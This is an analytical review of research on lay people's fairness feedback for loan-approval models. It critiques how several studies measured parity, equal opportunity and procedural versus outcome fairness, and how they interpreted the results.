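Nakao and colleagues had the advantage of a model whose weights people could interpret correctly. Of their 388 participants, 230 suggested new weights, for 3.7 applications each on average. For each application, the researchers averaged the suggested weights and recalculated the decision, keeping the old weights where nobody had suggested any. The parity ratio for nationality rose from 0.718 to 0.814, just above the customary threshold of 0.8.

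This was a simulation on 300 applications, and a bank could not easily adopt the method. Each application that participants had adjusted got its own formula, so two applicants with identical details could receive different answers because participants had seen only one of their applications. Anyone who believes that the same rules should apply to everyone would call that unfair, regardless of its effect on the ratio.

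The researchers also tested each person's suggestions separately, averaging that person's weights into a single set and applying it to everyone. Suggestions from exactly half of the 230 participants raised the parity ratio, to an average of 0.91, while the rest lowered it, to an average of 0.63. One would expect this split if people had adjusted the weights without considering nationality. The average gain (0.19) was about twice the average loss (0.09), which helps to explain how the pooled result could improve even though half of the individual results were worse. Since the improved ratios had an average of 0.91 and a standard deviation of 0.15, a fair number of those models probably overshot and approved foreigners more often than citizens.

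One might expect the two halves to differ in how they treated nationality, but they did not differ significantly (p = 0.27). They differed in other features:

| Feature | Average weight, people who raised the ratio | Average weight, people who lowered it | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit risk level | −0.81 | −1.00 | < 0.001 |
| Type of loan | −0.07 | 0.04 | < 0.001 |
| Joint mortgage | −0.14 | 0.13 | 0.039 |
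| Years as a customer of the bank | −0.21 | 0.19 | 0.073 |

Nakao and colleagues list all four as large differences, though the last is not statistically significant at the usual 0.05 level. The 115 people who lowered the ratio all gave credit risk almost the same weight (standard deviation below 0.001), so they probably had not changed it.

The most plausible explanation is that these features are related to nationality. Recent immigrants can't have been customers of one of the country's banks for long. A participant who thinks the bank should reward loyal customers will therefore lower the ratio, and one who considers loyalty irrelevant will raise it, even if neither is thinking about nationality.

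### Small gains in study 1

Taka and colleagues measured more metrics than Nakao and colleagues and found smaller changes. The table gives the results for the global model in study 1, with the marks of all 58 participants. Lower is better for the equal opportunity and average odds differences.

| | Original model | All marks | Unfair marks only | Marks and weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 66.59% | 66.11% | 64.95% | 65.53% |
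| Parity ratio: gender | 0.76 | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| Parity ratio: marital status | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| Parity ratio: age | 0.46 | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.47 |
| Equal opportunity difference: gender | 0.14 | 0.13 | 0.14 | 0.13 |
| Equal opportunity difference: marital status | 0.23 | 0.21 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| Equal opportunity difference: age | 0.39 | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.38 |
| Average odds difference: gender | 0.15 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
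| Average odds difference: marital status | 0.27 | 0.28 | 0.24 | 0.26 |
| Average odds difference: age | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.44 |

Parity and equal opportunity improved slightly for every protected attribute under every recipe. On average, parity improved by 2% of its starting value and equal opportunity by 7%. None of the parity ratios reached 0.8, though the one for gender came close. Accuracy fell, and it fell most when the researchers used only unfair marks. That recipe also produced the largest gains for marital status.

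It is doubtful that gains this small come from the participants' judgement. The researchers compared the retrained models with the original one, but not with models retrained on random marks, so adding any flipped records at all might have produced similar gains. The results also differ between the two versions of the paper. Using all marks lowered the parity ratio for marital status by 3.6% in the 2023 version but raised it by 1.8% in the 2024 revision. With weights, the ratio for age fell by 5.8% in the 2023 version and rose by 1.0% in the 2024 one. Both versions used marks from the same 58 people and reported the same parity ratios for the original model.

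Some of the percentages are misleading. In 2023 the researchers reported a very large improvement for age in conditional demographic disparity, one of the less common group metrics. Its starting value was about 0.0003, so a negligible change could look like a large improvement or a large decline. In the revision, the same metric for age changed by −199%, +161% or +404%, depending on how the model was retrained.

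The personal models in study 1 varied between participants. About a quarter of participants worsened the parity ratio for gender, and most of these people also worsened it for marital status and age. Nearly everyone improved the average odds difference for gender, but most worsened it for marital status and age. The researchers found no link between participants' own age, gender or ethnicity and their effect on either measure.

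### Losses in study 2

The global model trained on the marks from study 2 was worse in several ways, even though those marks should have been better informed. The 66 participants could watch the parity ratio and the average odds difference change as they worked. The ideal counterfactual score is 1.

| | Original model | Unfair marks | Unfair marks and weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 69.9% | 69.2% | 68.0% |
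| Parity ratio: gender | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.78 |
| Parity ratio: marital status | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.69 |
| Parity ratio: age | 0.68 | 0.63 | 0.53 |
| Average odds difference: gender | 0.14 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| Average odds difference: marital status | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.24 |
| Average odds difference: age | 0.34 | 0.39 | 0.42 |
| Counterfactual score: gender | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.88 |
| Counterfactual score: marital status | 0.92 | 0.93 | 0.94 |
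| Counterfactual score: age | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.85 |

The parity ratio for gender was 0.83 in the model trained on people's marks alone and 0.78 in the model that also used weights. The original model had passed the researchers' own test, but the weighted model failed it, even though people had been trying to make the model fairer. Taka and colleagues describe the losses for gender as slight and write that the ratio remains above 0.8, which is true only without the weights.

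The weights may have caused this directly. The researchers report an infinite average change in the weight for gender, which happens when someone raises a weight from zero. So at least one participant moved the gender slider up in a model that gave gender no weight, perhaps to help women or by accident. But a higher weight only makes XGBoost more likely to consider gender, which doesn't necessarily help women.

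Taka and colleagues conclude that participants seemed to focus on marital status, and report an average improvement of 2.77% for it over both recipes. That average includes only the five results that improved. The sixth, the parity ratio with weights, got worse by 2.84%, and including it reduces the average to 1.8%.

Accuracy fell only slightly. On the test set of 1,000 applications, the drop from 69.9% to 69.2% is seven more wrong predictions, and the drop to 68.0% is 19. A test set this small also makes the fairness figures uncertain, especially for age, which is split into several bands.

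In the personal models, the parity ratio for age fell by 6.9% on average with marks alone, to about 0.63. Participants had this figure on the screen throughout. Perhaps they didn't notice the drop, couldn't find a response that raised the ratio, or thought that younger and older applicants should get loans at different rates. The same models improved on the average odds difference for age, from 0.34 to 0.32. The same marks can worsen one metric and improve the other when age bands differ in how often they repay.

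### What counts as bad feedback

Both research teams worry about participants who make a model less fair. Nakao and colleagues write that not all users give good feedback and hope for mechanisms that guard against bad input. Taka and colleagues discuss "bad actors" who could deliberately add unfairness to a model. They suggest defining bad feedback, identifying the people who consistently give it, and then either ignoring those people and discarding their personal models or leaving out particular marks. They admit that defining bad feedback is a problem because the definition depends on the choice of metric.

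Researchers asked lay users because experts had no good way to choose between fairness metrics. If the researchers then use the parity ratio to decide whose answers are good, they are themselves making the choice they wanted participants to make.

Suppose a model approves 50 of 100 younger applicants and 80 of 100 older ones, a parity ratio of 0.63. A participant who cares only about affordability opens five approved applications from younger people, decides that none of them can afford the repayments and marks all five as unfair. If the retrained model follows these marks exactly and changes nothing else, the ratio drops to 45 ÷ 80, or 0.56. Another participant who applies the same standard happens to open five approved applications from older people who can't afford the repayments, and the ratio rises to 50 ÷ 75, or 0.67. By this metric, the first participant made the model less fair and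 the second made it fairer, although they differed only in which applications they opened.

Discarding the bad feedback would make the results look better but no more informative. If Nakao and colleagues had removed the 115 people who lowered the ratio, the remaining suggestions would have favoured a higher ratio almost by construction. A bank that wants only a higher parity ratio doesn't need participants, because an engineer can quickly lower the cut-off for foreigners.

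Taka and colleagues' choice of metric involves the same circular reasoning. After study 1 they argued that the average odds difference would be a good measure for gender because it was the metric that most participants had improved. That shows that participants' marks can change the metric, not that participants cared about it. In study 2 the average odds difference for gender got worse in both global models, and the researchers took the size of its changes as further support for using it.

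Still, some feedback is bad. A participant could mark every foreigner's approval as unfair out of hostility to foreigners, and a fall in the parity ratio would then be a reasonable warning. But the ratio would also fall if a participant rewarded loyal customers. To tell the two apart, a researcher would need to ask participants for their reasons, or show them the same application twice with only the nationality changed and see whether their answers change.

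Another option is to judge each person's model by that person's own idea of fairness. For the 31 participants in study 2 who had chosen equal treatment, that would be the counterfactual score. Taka and colleagues reported this score as an average over all participants, which improved by about 2% for age. The change for those 31 alone would be more informative. The researchers propose letting people state which metrics and attributes they are trying to improve.

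*Towards Inclusive Fairness Evaluation Via Eliciting Disagreement Feedback From Non-expert Stakeholders* (Telukunta and Nadendla, 2025) uses people's disagreement with a model's decisions to estimate its group fairness. The method can calculate some notions of fairness exactly, such as calibration, where a given score means the same thing in every group. For others, such as equal opportunity, it can only set upper and lower bounds, because the correct labels are unknown. It treats people's judgement as the standard, so there is no separate standard for discarding answers. But it also inherits whatever prejudices those people have.

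### Models that nobody asked for

Taka and colleagues concede that their global model "blends" people's perceptions of fairness. In Nakao and colleagues' study, the people who raised the parity ratio gave years as a customer an average weight of −0.21, and those who lowered it gave it 0.19. Averaging these weights gives about −0.01, so a blended model would practically ignore how long someone has been with the bank, which might be a reasonable compromise but is not what either group asked for.

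In study 2, using both marks and weights improved the average odds difference for age in most participants' personal models, by 6.8% on average. When the researchers trained a single global model on everyone's marks and weights, the same metric got worse by 24%. Taka and colleagues point to repetition in the pooled data. Many people had marked the same applications, sometimes in opposite ways, so the global model was trained on a lot of near-identical records.

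Taka and colleagues infer from this that marks have much stronger effects in personal models. Their own averages do not support this, since the parity ratio for age fell by 5.6% on average in the personal models with weights and by 23% in the global one. But a few individuals did change the metrics a great deal, so marks may have strong effects on single models that cancel out in the average. Taka and colleagues leave open how to combine personal models into one that a lender could use.

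## Does "unfair" mean an unjust outcome, a bad procedure or a wrong prediction?

Taka and colleagues discuss whether participants who marked a prediction as unfair were judging its fairness or its "correctness". They call the distinction "not really helpful" because it only puts outcome fairness ahead of procedural fairness. They think the marks reflect conflicting notions of fairness, and cite as evidence that people reweighted attributes that no discrimination law protects, such as car ownership and years in the current job.

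Their objection has some force because researchers use the same repayment records to check predictions and to calculate equal opportunity and the average odds difference. If researchers use these tools to sort every mark into "fairness" or "correctness", neither category fits a participant who thinks a lender shouldn't ask about cars. That participant may have no view on who should get the loan or whether the applicant would repay.

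But this is a reason to add a category for procedure, whereas the researchers' answer removes the categories altogether. Their answer also uses "correct" in two senses. Taka and colleagues define procedural fairness as deciding in a "logical, correct manner", which describes the method, while a correct prediction is one that matches what happens. Suppose a lender uses accurate facts and a sensible rule to approve 100 people who each have a 95% chance of repaying. About five will default, and those predictions will be wrong even though the lender treated all 100 people the same way. A lender that drew lots would also get some predictions right, without using a sensible rule.

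### One refusal and four complaints

Suppose the model refuses a foreign applicant who has a low income and no car but has repaid every earlier loan on time. Four participants mark the refusal as unfair, each for a different reason. Under the method that Taka and colleagues used, all four marks enter the training data as the same record, her application with the label "approve".

| Complaint | What it concerns | What the new label does |
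|---|---|---|
| She would repay | The prediction | Records the participant's belief as a fact |
| The bank refuses foreigners too often | The outcome for a group | May narrow or widen the gap |
| Car ownership shouldn't count | The procedure | Leaves car ownership in the model |
| A similar applicant got a loan | Consistency | Favours approving her, even if the other approval was the mistake |

The new label makes sense for the participant who thinks she would repay, because a label in the training data is a claim about repayment, but the lender still doesn't know whether the claim is true.

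The participant who is worried about foreigners could end up with a worse result. Suppose the model approves 20 of 50 foreigners (40%) and 120 of 200 citizens (60%), a parity ratio of 0.67. Suppose retraining then makes low income matter less for people with a clean record, so the model also approves her and ten low-income citizens. Both rates rise, to 42% and 65%, but the ratio falls to 0.65.

Approving one more applicant without a car does almost nothing for the participant who objects to the use of car ownership. It might slightly weaken the link between cars and approval, but the model will still use car ownership to assess the next applicant. Deleting the feature would meet the objection, but the model might still refuse the original applicant because of her income. This participant could accept that refusal, but the participant who believes she would repay the loan could not.

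A complaint that a similar applicant got a loan doesn't show which of the two decisions was wrong. If the other applicant is a citizen, the participant may suspect discrimination, which the bank can check by changing only the nationality in the refused applicant's file. Approving the refused applicant could even lower the consistency score. If only one of her five most similar applicants got a loan, their approval rate is 0.2, so refusing her differs from it by 0.2, while approving her would differ by 0.8.

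### A loan the applicant can't afford

Suppose the model approves someone who earns 1,500 a month and spends 1,200 on rent, food and existing debts. The new loan would cost 250 a month. A participant marks the approval as unfair because the applicant can't live on the remaining 50, and the researchers add the application to the training data as a refusal.

The participant may expect the applicant to default, in which case the complaint is about a wrong prediction. But the applicant might pay every instalment on time by going without heating or borrowing from a sister. Because the Home Credit label covers only payment difficulties, the prediction would then count as correct even though the loan was unaffordable. The participant might also think the approval is unfair to someone else, such as an applicant with more money to spare whom the model rejected.

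Refusal is also a crude response to this complaint. A loan half the size would cost about 125 a month and leave the applicant with 175, but a model that can only approve or refuse cannot offer it.

### What the clicks can show

Taka and colleagues had to infer people's motives from the logs. They claim that fewer than half of the participants interacted with the protected attributes, but this is false for age in study 2 and doubtful for study 1. In study 1, it holds for gender, age and marital status separately. However, the 28 people who changed the weight on gender were 57% of the 49 who suggested any weights. Between 28 and 49 people changed at least one of the three weights, which could easily be a majority of all 58 participants.

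They also give car ownership as an example of a feature participants might have considered irrelevant or unfairly used. Participants who changed its weight cut it by 63% on average in study 1 but raised it by 5% on average in study 2. The studies used different models and samples, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but study 2 offers little support for this example.

Even a clear reduction in the weight given to car ownership would be ambiguous. Someone might lower it because they think that lenders shouldn't ask about cars, that owning a car doesn't predict repayment, or that the question disadvantages poorer applicants.

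Repayment records could help separate these motives. The researchers had no repayment records for the applications in study 1, but they took the 100 applications for study 2 from the labeled part of the data, so they knew whether each client had experienced payment difficulties.

Participants apparently did not know whether any particular applicant had repaid. They saw the model's overall accuracy and, next to the average odds difference, bars for the lowest and highest approval rates among repayers and non-repayers. The researchers needed repayment records to draw those bars, but they do not describe showing participants any individual applicant's record. Participants could see that the model was wrong about 30% of the time but not which decisions were wrong, so anyone who marked a decision as a wrong prediction was probably guessing.

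The researchers could still have checked whether participants marked wrong predictions more often than chance, but they do not report this comparison. Suppose the model was wrong about 30 of the 100 applications and each participant marked ten. Random marking would hit three wrong predictions on average. An average of five would suggest that participants had some ability to spot errors, but half of their reversals would still turn correct predictions into wrong ones.

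After retraining with only the unfair marks from study 1 added, the model made about 490 more wrong predictions on a test set of 30,000 applications. This loss of accuracy doesn't show that participants were uninterested in correctness, because they could have been trying hard to find errors, and doing better than chance, while still adding more false labels than true ones.

### Correctness as part of a fair procedure

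Psychologists had a similar argument about fairness at work. Colquitt, Conlon and colleagues (2001) combined the results of 183 studies in *Justice at the Millennium*. They write that before 1975 researchers mostly examined outcomes, such as whether people's pay matched their contribution. Then John Thibaut and Laurens Walker studied legal disputes and found that people would give up control over the verdict as long as they controlled how their case was presented.

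In 1980 the psychologist Gerald Leventhal extended the idea beyond the courtroom. By Colquitt and colleagues' account, he proposed six criteria for a fair procedure:

- It treats people consistently, and does so over time.
- It is free from bias, for example because the decision-maker has no stake in the result.
- It uses accurate information.
- It includes a way to correct flawed decisions.
- It meets ethical standards.
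- It takes account of the views of the groups affected.

Two of the six, accurate information and the correction of mistakes, concern correctness. This supports Taka and colleagues, because a participant who thinks the bank has the wrong income on file is making a procedural complaint. But these two don't cover every wrong prediction. The bank may have had accurate facts about the foreign applicant and weighed them sensibly, and she might still have repaid.

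Colquitt and colleagues also measured how far people separate fair outcomes from fair procedures. Ratings of the two had a correlation of 0.48, or 0.57 after a correction for unreliable questionnaires. At 0.57, one rating accounts for about a third of the variation in the other. The uncorrected correlation was 0.27 when researchers measured people's control over the process, and 0.63 when they combined several aspects of procedure and personal treatment in one scale. A researcher who asks a general question about procedure is therefore more likely to conclude that people don't distinguish it from the outcome.

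Leventhal expected outcomes to matter more than procedures in people's overall judgements of fairness. When Colquitt and colleagues compared how different types of fairness affected 11 reactions, including job satisfaction and trust, outcome fairness had the largest separate effect on only two: satisfaction with the outcome itself and withdrawal from the job, such as absence or quitting. Research reviewed in *High procedural fairness* found that employees' support for a decision depended less on whether it favoured them when they considered the procedure fair.

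So Taka and colleagues are right that the workplace evidence gives researchers little reason to rank outcomes above procedures. But that evidence comes mostly from people judging how an organization treated them, whereas participants in the loan studies judged decisions about strangers.

Russell Cropanzano and Maureen Ambrose argue against separating procedures from outcomes too sharply. In their "monistic" view, as Colquitt and colleagues describe it, people base their opinion of a procedure largely on its results, and the same thing can be a procedure in one setting and an outcome in another. For example, a credit score is the outcome of a credit bureau's procedure and an input to the lender's. A participant who calls the score unfair could be complaining about the bureau's outcome or the lender's procedure.

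### Agreeing with a decision but thinking it undeserved

Kasinidou, Kleanthous and colleagues (2021), in *I agree with the decision, but they didn't deserve this*, surveyed 99 students in computing and related fields, so the participants were not lay users. For algorithmic decisions about car insurance, an overbooked flight and a loan, the students separately rated whether they agreed with the decision, whether the process was fair and whether the person deserved the outcome.

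The title suggests that many students agreed with a decision they thought undeserved. In the insurance scenario, 37.4% agreed with the decision and 49.5% thought the person did not deserve the outcome. In the flight scenario, the figures were 18.2% and 61.6%. But each pair adds up to less than 100%, so it's possible that no student was in both groups. Ratings of agreement and deservingness were strongly correlated (0.795), but they differed significantly in both scenarios, so students didn't treat the two questions as identical. A student who was neutral about the decision and thought it mildly undeserved would contribute to that difference without fitting the title.

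The loan scenario has three versions with different outcomes, but the system considers gender, race and repayment rate in all of them. Two people who are identical except for race and repayment rate each ask for $50,000, and the lender has only $50,000. The system either splits the money equally, divides it in proportion to the repayment rates ($31,818 and $18,181) or gives it all to one person. The students rated the proportional split as the most just and giving it all to one person as the least.

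The students also changed their ratings of whether the process was fair and whether the factors were appropriate, although the listed factors were the same each time. This fits the monistic view that people judge a procedure partly by its result. But only the proportional version showed a repayment rate, 70% for one applicant, and made the calculation easy to follow, so the students may have been reacting to a better explanation.

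### The same decision for different reasons

A model can have acceptable outcomes and a poor procedure, or the reverse, though people may mix up the two. Popoola and Sheppard (2026), in *Do Fair Models Reason Fairly?*, looked for models that make the same decision about similar people in different groups but base it on different features. They had no human participants and instead trained neural networks on several data sets, including German Credit and 2024 mortgage records filed under the Home Mortgage Disclosure Act.

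For each applicant, they found the most similar person in the other group, judging by financial features such as income and loan amount, with the same recorded label. They then calculated how much each feature had contributed to the two predictions and measured the angle θ between the two sets of contributions:

score = ½ × √(2 × (1 − cos θ))

The score is 0 if the features contributed in the same proportions and 1 if they contributed in exactly opposite directions. Popoola and Sheppard call it hidden bias when the predictions match but the contributions differ.

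The clearest result comes from the mortgage data, where a model with no fairness repair approved white and non-white applicants at rates that differed by only 2.8 percentage points. Among applicants with the same recorded label, the gaps were at most 0.6 points. Yet 50.7% of applicants fell into the hidden-bias category. When the researchers added a training penalty for differing contributions, that share fell to 1%, with a small average loss in predictive performance.

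The German Credit result is weaker evidence that models can have fair outcomes and unfair reasoning, because the models' outcomes weren't fair. Three standard repairs left about 90% of applicants in the hidden-bias category, but the repaired models still had equalized-odds gaps of 0.18 to 0.34.

The measure can also show a difference in reasoning when a lender uses the same formula for everybody, which affects both results. Suppose income and savings count equally in that formula. One applicant is two points above the baseline on income and average on savings, and another is the reverse. They get the same total and both get the loan, but their contributions are at right angles and the score is 0.71. Popoola and Sheppard limit this problem by matching people with similar finances, but the matches aren't perfect, and the model also uses features they left out of the matching. They do not state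 how high a score must be before the reasoning counts as different, so the 50.7% is hard to interpret.

Still, a lender could pass every outcome test while judging men mainly on their credit scores and women mainly on their employment history. A participant who objected to this would have a serious complaint, and reversing the label on one decision would not address it.

### A different repair for each complaint

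The distinction is useful mainly because each complaint calls for a different response. If participants think the bank underestimates people like the foreign applicant, the bank can lend to a random sample of them and see how many repay. If they object to the model using car ownership, the bank can remove that feature and accept any loss of accuracy. If they object that a similar applicant got a loan, it can compare the two files to find out which feature made the difference. Someone who thinks a loan is unaffordable may only want the bank to offer a smaller one.

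The fixes can also conflict. A lower cut-off for foreigners would address one complaint, but anyone who cares about consistency would have a new reason to object, and the model would still use car ownership.

Taka and colleagues don't want procedural complaints to be treated as less important than outcomes, but their method makes this difficult because they evaluate the retrained models mostly with outcome metrics.

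A short question after each mark would separate many of the complaints. It should allow more than one answer, because someone might think both that the applicant would repay and that the bank shouldn't ask about cars. It should also let participants answer in their own words, since a fixed menu could prompt them to pick whichever reason sounds best. The prototype in *Empowering Affected Individuals to Shape AI Fairness Assessments* (2026) goes further and gives people separate tools for writing their own outcome and procedural criteria. When Luo and colleagues asked 30 people directly how they would assess a loan model, 26 reasoned about outcomes and four about which features the model ought to use.

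## Interviews in which people build their own fairness tests

In a study of 30 people presented at the CHI conference in April 2026, Luo and colleagues gave participants the job that AI experts usually do: deciding which features to check for bias, choosing a metric for each one and setting a limit on how much unfairness to accept. A researcher sat with one participant at a time and asked them to think aloud as they worked, because researchers have to guess at people's reasons when they only mark something as unfair. In February 2026, largely the same team published *Empowering Affected Individuals to Shape AI Fairness Assessments*, a study of 18 people that began by asking them what fairness meant to them.

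| | 30-person study | 18-person study |
|---|---|---|
| Average session | about 110 minutes | about 95 minutes |
| First request | pick the features that matter for fairness | say in your own words what fairness means |
| Tests on offer | eight standard metrics or a custom one | the same eight, combinations of them, new formulas, rules about features |
| Participants analysed | 26 | 18 |
| Result | 128 pairs of a feature and a test | 47 criteria |

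All participants were lay users. Both studies used the German Credit dataset and a logistic regression model that was right 76% of the time. Calling every applicant a good risk would be right about 70% of the time.

### Which features people wanted to check

Participants in the 30-person study could browse 200 applicants and see each person's features, the model's prediction and the recorded credit rating, so unlike the people in the Home Credit studies, they could see which predictions were wrong. Charts showed the model's weights and how the features influenced one another. The researchers did not tell participants how the model would have rated them, because people tend to find a system fairer when it favours them.

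In the first task, which took about 20 minutes, people picked features and dragged them into order of importance. They picked features on which they did not want the model to discriminate and mostly skipped those that seemed a reasonable basis for a credit decision. Picking "telephone" (whether the applicant had registered a phone number) therefore suggested that the person was suspicious of its use. Loan amount was the only one of the 20 features that nobody picked.

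The 26 people whose answers Luo and colleagues analysed picked six features each on average. Gender and foreign-worker status were the most common choices (21 people each), followed by age (20), telephone (15), number of dependents (12) and the purpose of the loan (10). AI experts who work with the same data often check only the first three. Sixteen participants said they chose protected or sensitive features because these had nothing to do with repaying a loan, and 12 objected to judging people by inborn traits or social labels. Objections to other features were more practical. One person said "the whole telephone thing, I think that's just nonsense". Eight thought a lender shouldn't prejudge people's choices, such as what they want to buy.

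The 26 participants disagreed about which feature mattered most, and eight ranked something other than gender, age or foreign-worker status first. At the end of the session, the researchers pointed out that fairness metrics can conflict and let everyone revise their ranking. Ten people did, most of them by moving a single feature, usually within their top three. One dropped credit history in favour of age, reasoning that credit history matters to a lender and age doesn't.

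### Which tests they chose

Participants then spent about 55 minutes, half the session, choosing a test for each feature. For every metric, the screen showed a plain description, a worked calculation, a chart and a picture of the individual applicants in each group.

| Test | Times chosen (of 128) |
|---|---|
| Counterfactual fairness | 31 |
| Custom test | 28 |
| Equal opportunity | 20 |
| Conditional statistical parity | 18 |
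| Consistency | 18 |
| Equalized odds | 10 |
| Predictive equality or outcome test | 3 |
| Demographic parity | 0 |

Only six of the 26 participants used the same test for every feature. Participants most often chose counterfactual fairness for age and telephone. One said of age, "changing the age, and that shouldn't change things". For foreign-worker status, people most often chose equalized odds, because they wanted foreign applicants to have the same chances as natives whether their credit was good or bad. Three people chose conditional statistical parity for dependents, since someone with many dependents might need a higher income and should be compared with people in a similar position.

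The totals count pairs of a feature and a fairness test rather than people, and three participants supplied 24 of the 128 pairs. One applied consistency to eight features, another applied equal opportunity to eight, and a third applied the same three-part custom test to eight. All the custom tests came from ten people, and two of them made nearly half.

Participants built most of their custom tests by joining existing metrics with "and", and at least 22 of the 28 tests include counterfactual fairness. Five others, from two people, require both equal opportunity and an equal "true negative rate", the share of non-repayers whom the model turns down. That share is one minus the approval rate among non-repayers, so these two people had recreated equalized odds, which was already one of the metrics offered.

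Nobody chose demographic parity, although experts use it often and it does well in some surveys that ask people to pick between rules. One likely reason is that participants could see everyone's recorded credit rating, which demographic parity ignores. The screen also listed each metric's strengths and limitations, and the wording may have discouraged people from choosing demographic parity. In the 18-person study, however, two people used it, and both combined it with counterfactual fairness.

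People picked about 160 features in all but did not test about a fifth of them. Most of the untested features were near the bottom of their rankings, which suggests that people ran out of time or energy.

### How much unfairness people accept

For each test, participants also set a fairness threshold between 0%, which accepts only a perfectly fair result, and 100%.

| Feature and test | People | Average threshold |
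|---|---|---|
| Age, counterfactual fairness | 5 | 6.00% |
| Telephone, counterfactual fairness | 6 | 4.75% |
| Dependents, conditional statistical parity | 3 | 3.50% |
| Foreign worker, equalized odds | 5 | 3.20% |

Luo and colleagues compare these figures with the 20% that the four-fifths rule allows and the 10% that developers often accept, and conclude that lay users are stricter than experts. The averages look strict, but individual thresholds vary widely. The six thresholds for telephone run from 0% to 10%. One participant accepted 20% on all eight of their features, and another accepted 40% for gender, foreign-worker status and the purpose of the loan. Neither participant's thresholds are in the table, because their combinations of feature and test were less common.

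The percentages also measure different things. In a counterfactual test, 6% means that changing age could change the decision for 12 of the 200 applicants. In equalized odds, 3.2% is a gap in percentage points between two groups' approval rates. The four-fifths rule limits the ratio of the two groups' rates, so the gap it allows grows with those rates. It allows a gap of 10 points if a lender approves 50% of the better-off group, and 18 points if the lender approves 90%.

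Thresholds of a few percent are hard to apply to 200 people. One screen from the tool compares men and women who had been in their jobs for more than four years. The model gave a good rating to 74 of 81 men (91%) and 14 of 15 women (93%). If it had refused one more of these women, their rate would have been 87%, almost 5 points below the men's instead of 2 points above. With a threshold of 3.5%, that one applicant's rating would determine whether the model counts as fair.

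Participants also set their thresholds without seeing how many good borrowers a lender would have to turn away, or how many more loans would fail, to get a gap below 3%. Some started at 0% and allowed a larger gap when they thought about what was practical, and 13 said there should be some room for unfairness. Their thresholds are better read as a sign of how seriously they took each problem than as limits a lender could adopt.

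Most thresholds in the 18-person study fell between 0% and 20%. Two people rejected using a single cut-off. One proposed calling a model fair if it met 80 to 100% of the conditions, partially fair if it met 70 to 79%, and unfair if it met less than 59%, but did not classify models that met 59 to 69%.

### From people's own words to formulas

In the 18-person study, researchers introduced the data, the model and the idea of legally protected features, then asked participants what fairness meant to them. They then showed participants cards explaining the eight metrics, which they described as examples that should not change anyone's view. When participants couldn't express an idea with the tool, they described or sketched it, and a researcher wrote the code on the spot.

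Thirteen people tried to imagine which biases others might face, and five drew on their own lives. One said, "I'm an immigrant. I was rejected before for that reason." Thirteen also set their own boundaries between groups. For example, one participant wanted to protect applicants over 65 as well as those under 25, while the usual practice with this data is to protect only the young.

Of the 47 criteria they wrote, 29 concerned outcomes and 18 concerned procedure. Fourteen people wrote at least one outcome criterion, 12 wrote at least one procedural criterion, and eight of them wrote both kinds. More than half of the procedural criteria simply kept features out of the model. One participant's rule, where F is the set of features used in training, was:

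gender ∉ F and foreign worker ∉ F and telephone ∉ F

This is fairness through unawareness, extended to a feature that no discrimination law covers. Another participant allowed the model to have gender and age but not to act on them. Here *w* is a feature's weight in the logistic regression:

*w*(credit history) ≠ 0 and *w*(savings) ≠ 0 and *w*(gender) = 0 and *w*(age) = 0 and *w*(credit history) > *w*(any other feature)

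Under this rule, credit history and savings must count, gender and age must not, and credit history must count most. The formula doesn't quite capture this. Ordinary training almost never gives a feature a weight of exactly 0, so nearly every model that includes gender would fail it. Weights can also be negative, so a feature that counts heavily against applicants would rank below credit history however strongly it affects the decisions.

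A third participant wanted two things at once for gender:

decision(features, gender = woman) = decision(features, gender = man), for every applicant

and

*a* among women = *a* among men

where *a* is the approval rate. The first line is counterfactual fairness and the second is demographic parity. Deleting gender guarantees only the first, and a lower cut-off for women would break it, so a lender would have to change how much the other features count until the two approval rates matched.

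Six criteria went beyond the standard metrics. One participant required the model to wrongly approve foreign and other workers equally often among those who had bad credit and wanted a loan of up to 24 months. Three other criteria measured the share of people with good credit whom the model turned down, without comparing groups.

The researchers had no standard way to score a procedural criterion, so they used the percentage of its rules that the model followed. A model that follows three of five rules scores 60%. Someone who writes five rules and sets a threshold of 25% will therefore accept a model that breaks one of them, even the rule against using gender.

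### Why procedural answers were rare in one study and common in the other

Luo and colleagues report that 26 of their 30 participants reasoned about outcomes and four about affordability. Two thirds of the participants in the 18-person study wrote procedural criteria. Much of the difference comes from how the researchers asked their questions and counted the answers.

Luo and colleagues designed their tasks and tool for outcome fairness. After picking features, participants could only attach metrics to them, so a person who wanted gender kept out of the model could not record that preference. Because some data did not fit this design, the researchers dropped everything from the four people who cared about affordability and wanted the model to use features that show whether someone can repay. They also dropped part of the data from three others who wanted certain features removed from training.

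This affects the published counts. One of those three wanted telephone, gender and foreign-worker status excluded, but the results list only age for that person. They therefore count among the five people who did not select gender, even though they objected to its use.

Together, the four and the three make seven of 30 people (23%) in Luo and colleagues' study who voiced a procedural idea, compared with 12 of 18 (67%) in the other study. But Luo and colleagues put each person in one category, while the 18-person study counted anyone who wrote a procedural criterion, including the eight who also wrote outcome criteria. Four of 30 people (13%) and four of 18 (22%) reasoned only about procedure, a difference that could easily be due to chance in samples this small.

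The 18-person study may have encouraged procedural answers, because participants had heard about the features and their weights before the open question and the tool had a panel for rules about features. But nine people asked to remove a feature from training, which the panel did not allow, so at least that part of the result did not come from the panel's options.

The two kinds of fairness are also harder to separate than the counts suggest. *Protecting the Protected Group* (2019) defines unawareness as a decision rule that gives the same answer when only the protected attribute changes, which is the simple counterfactual test. Luo and colleagues treated this test as outcome fairness and analysed it, but they treated a request to remove the feature as a different perspective and left it out. Counterfactual fairness appears, alone or in a custom test, in at least 53 of their 128 pairs. Many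 of the people behind those pairs may have wanted the same thing as the excluded participants, a model that ignores age or telephone.

### When other features stand in for gender

A model can discriminate by gender without having gender in its data. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) calls fairness through unawareness, or leaving out the protected attribute, ineffective because other features, or combinations of them, can reveal that attribute, as a name on a CV often does. Researchers call such features proxies.

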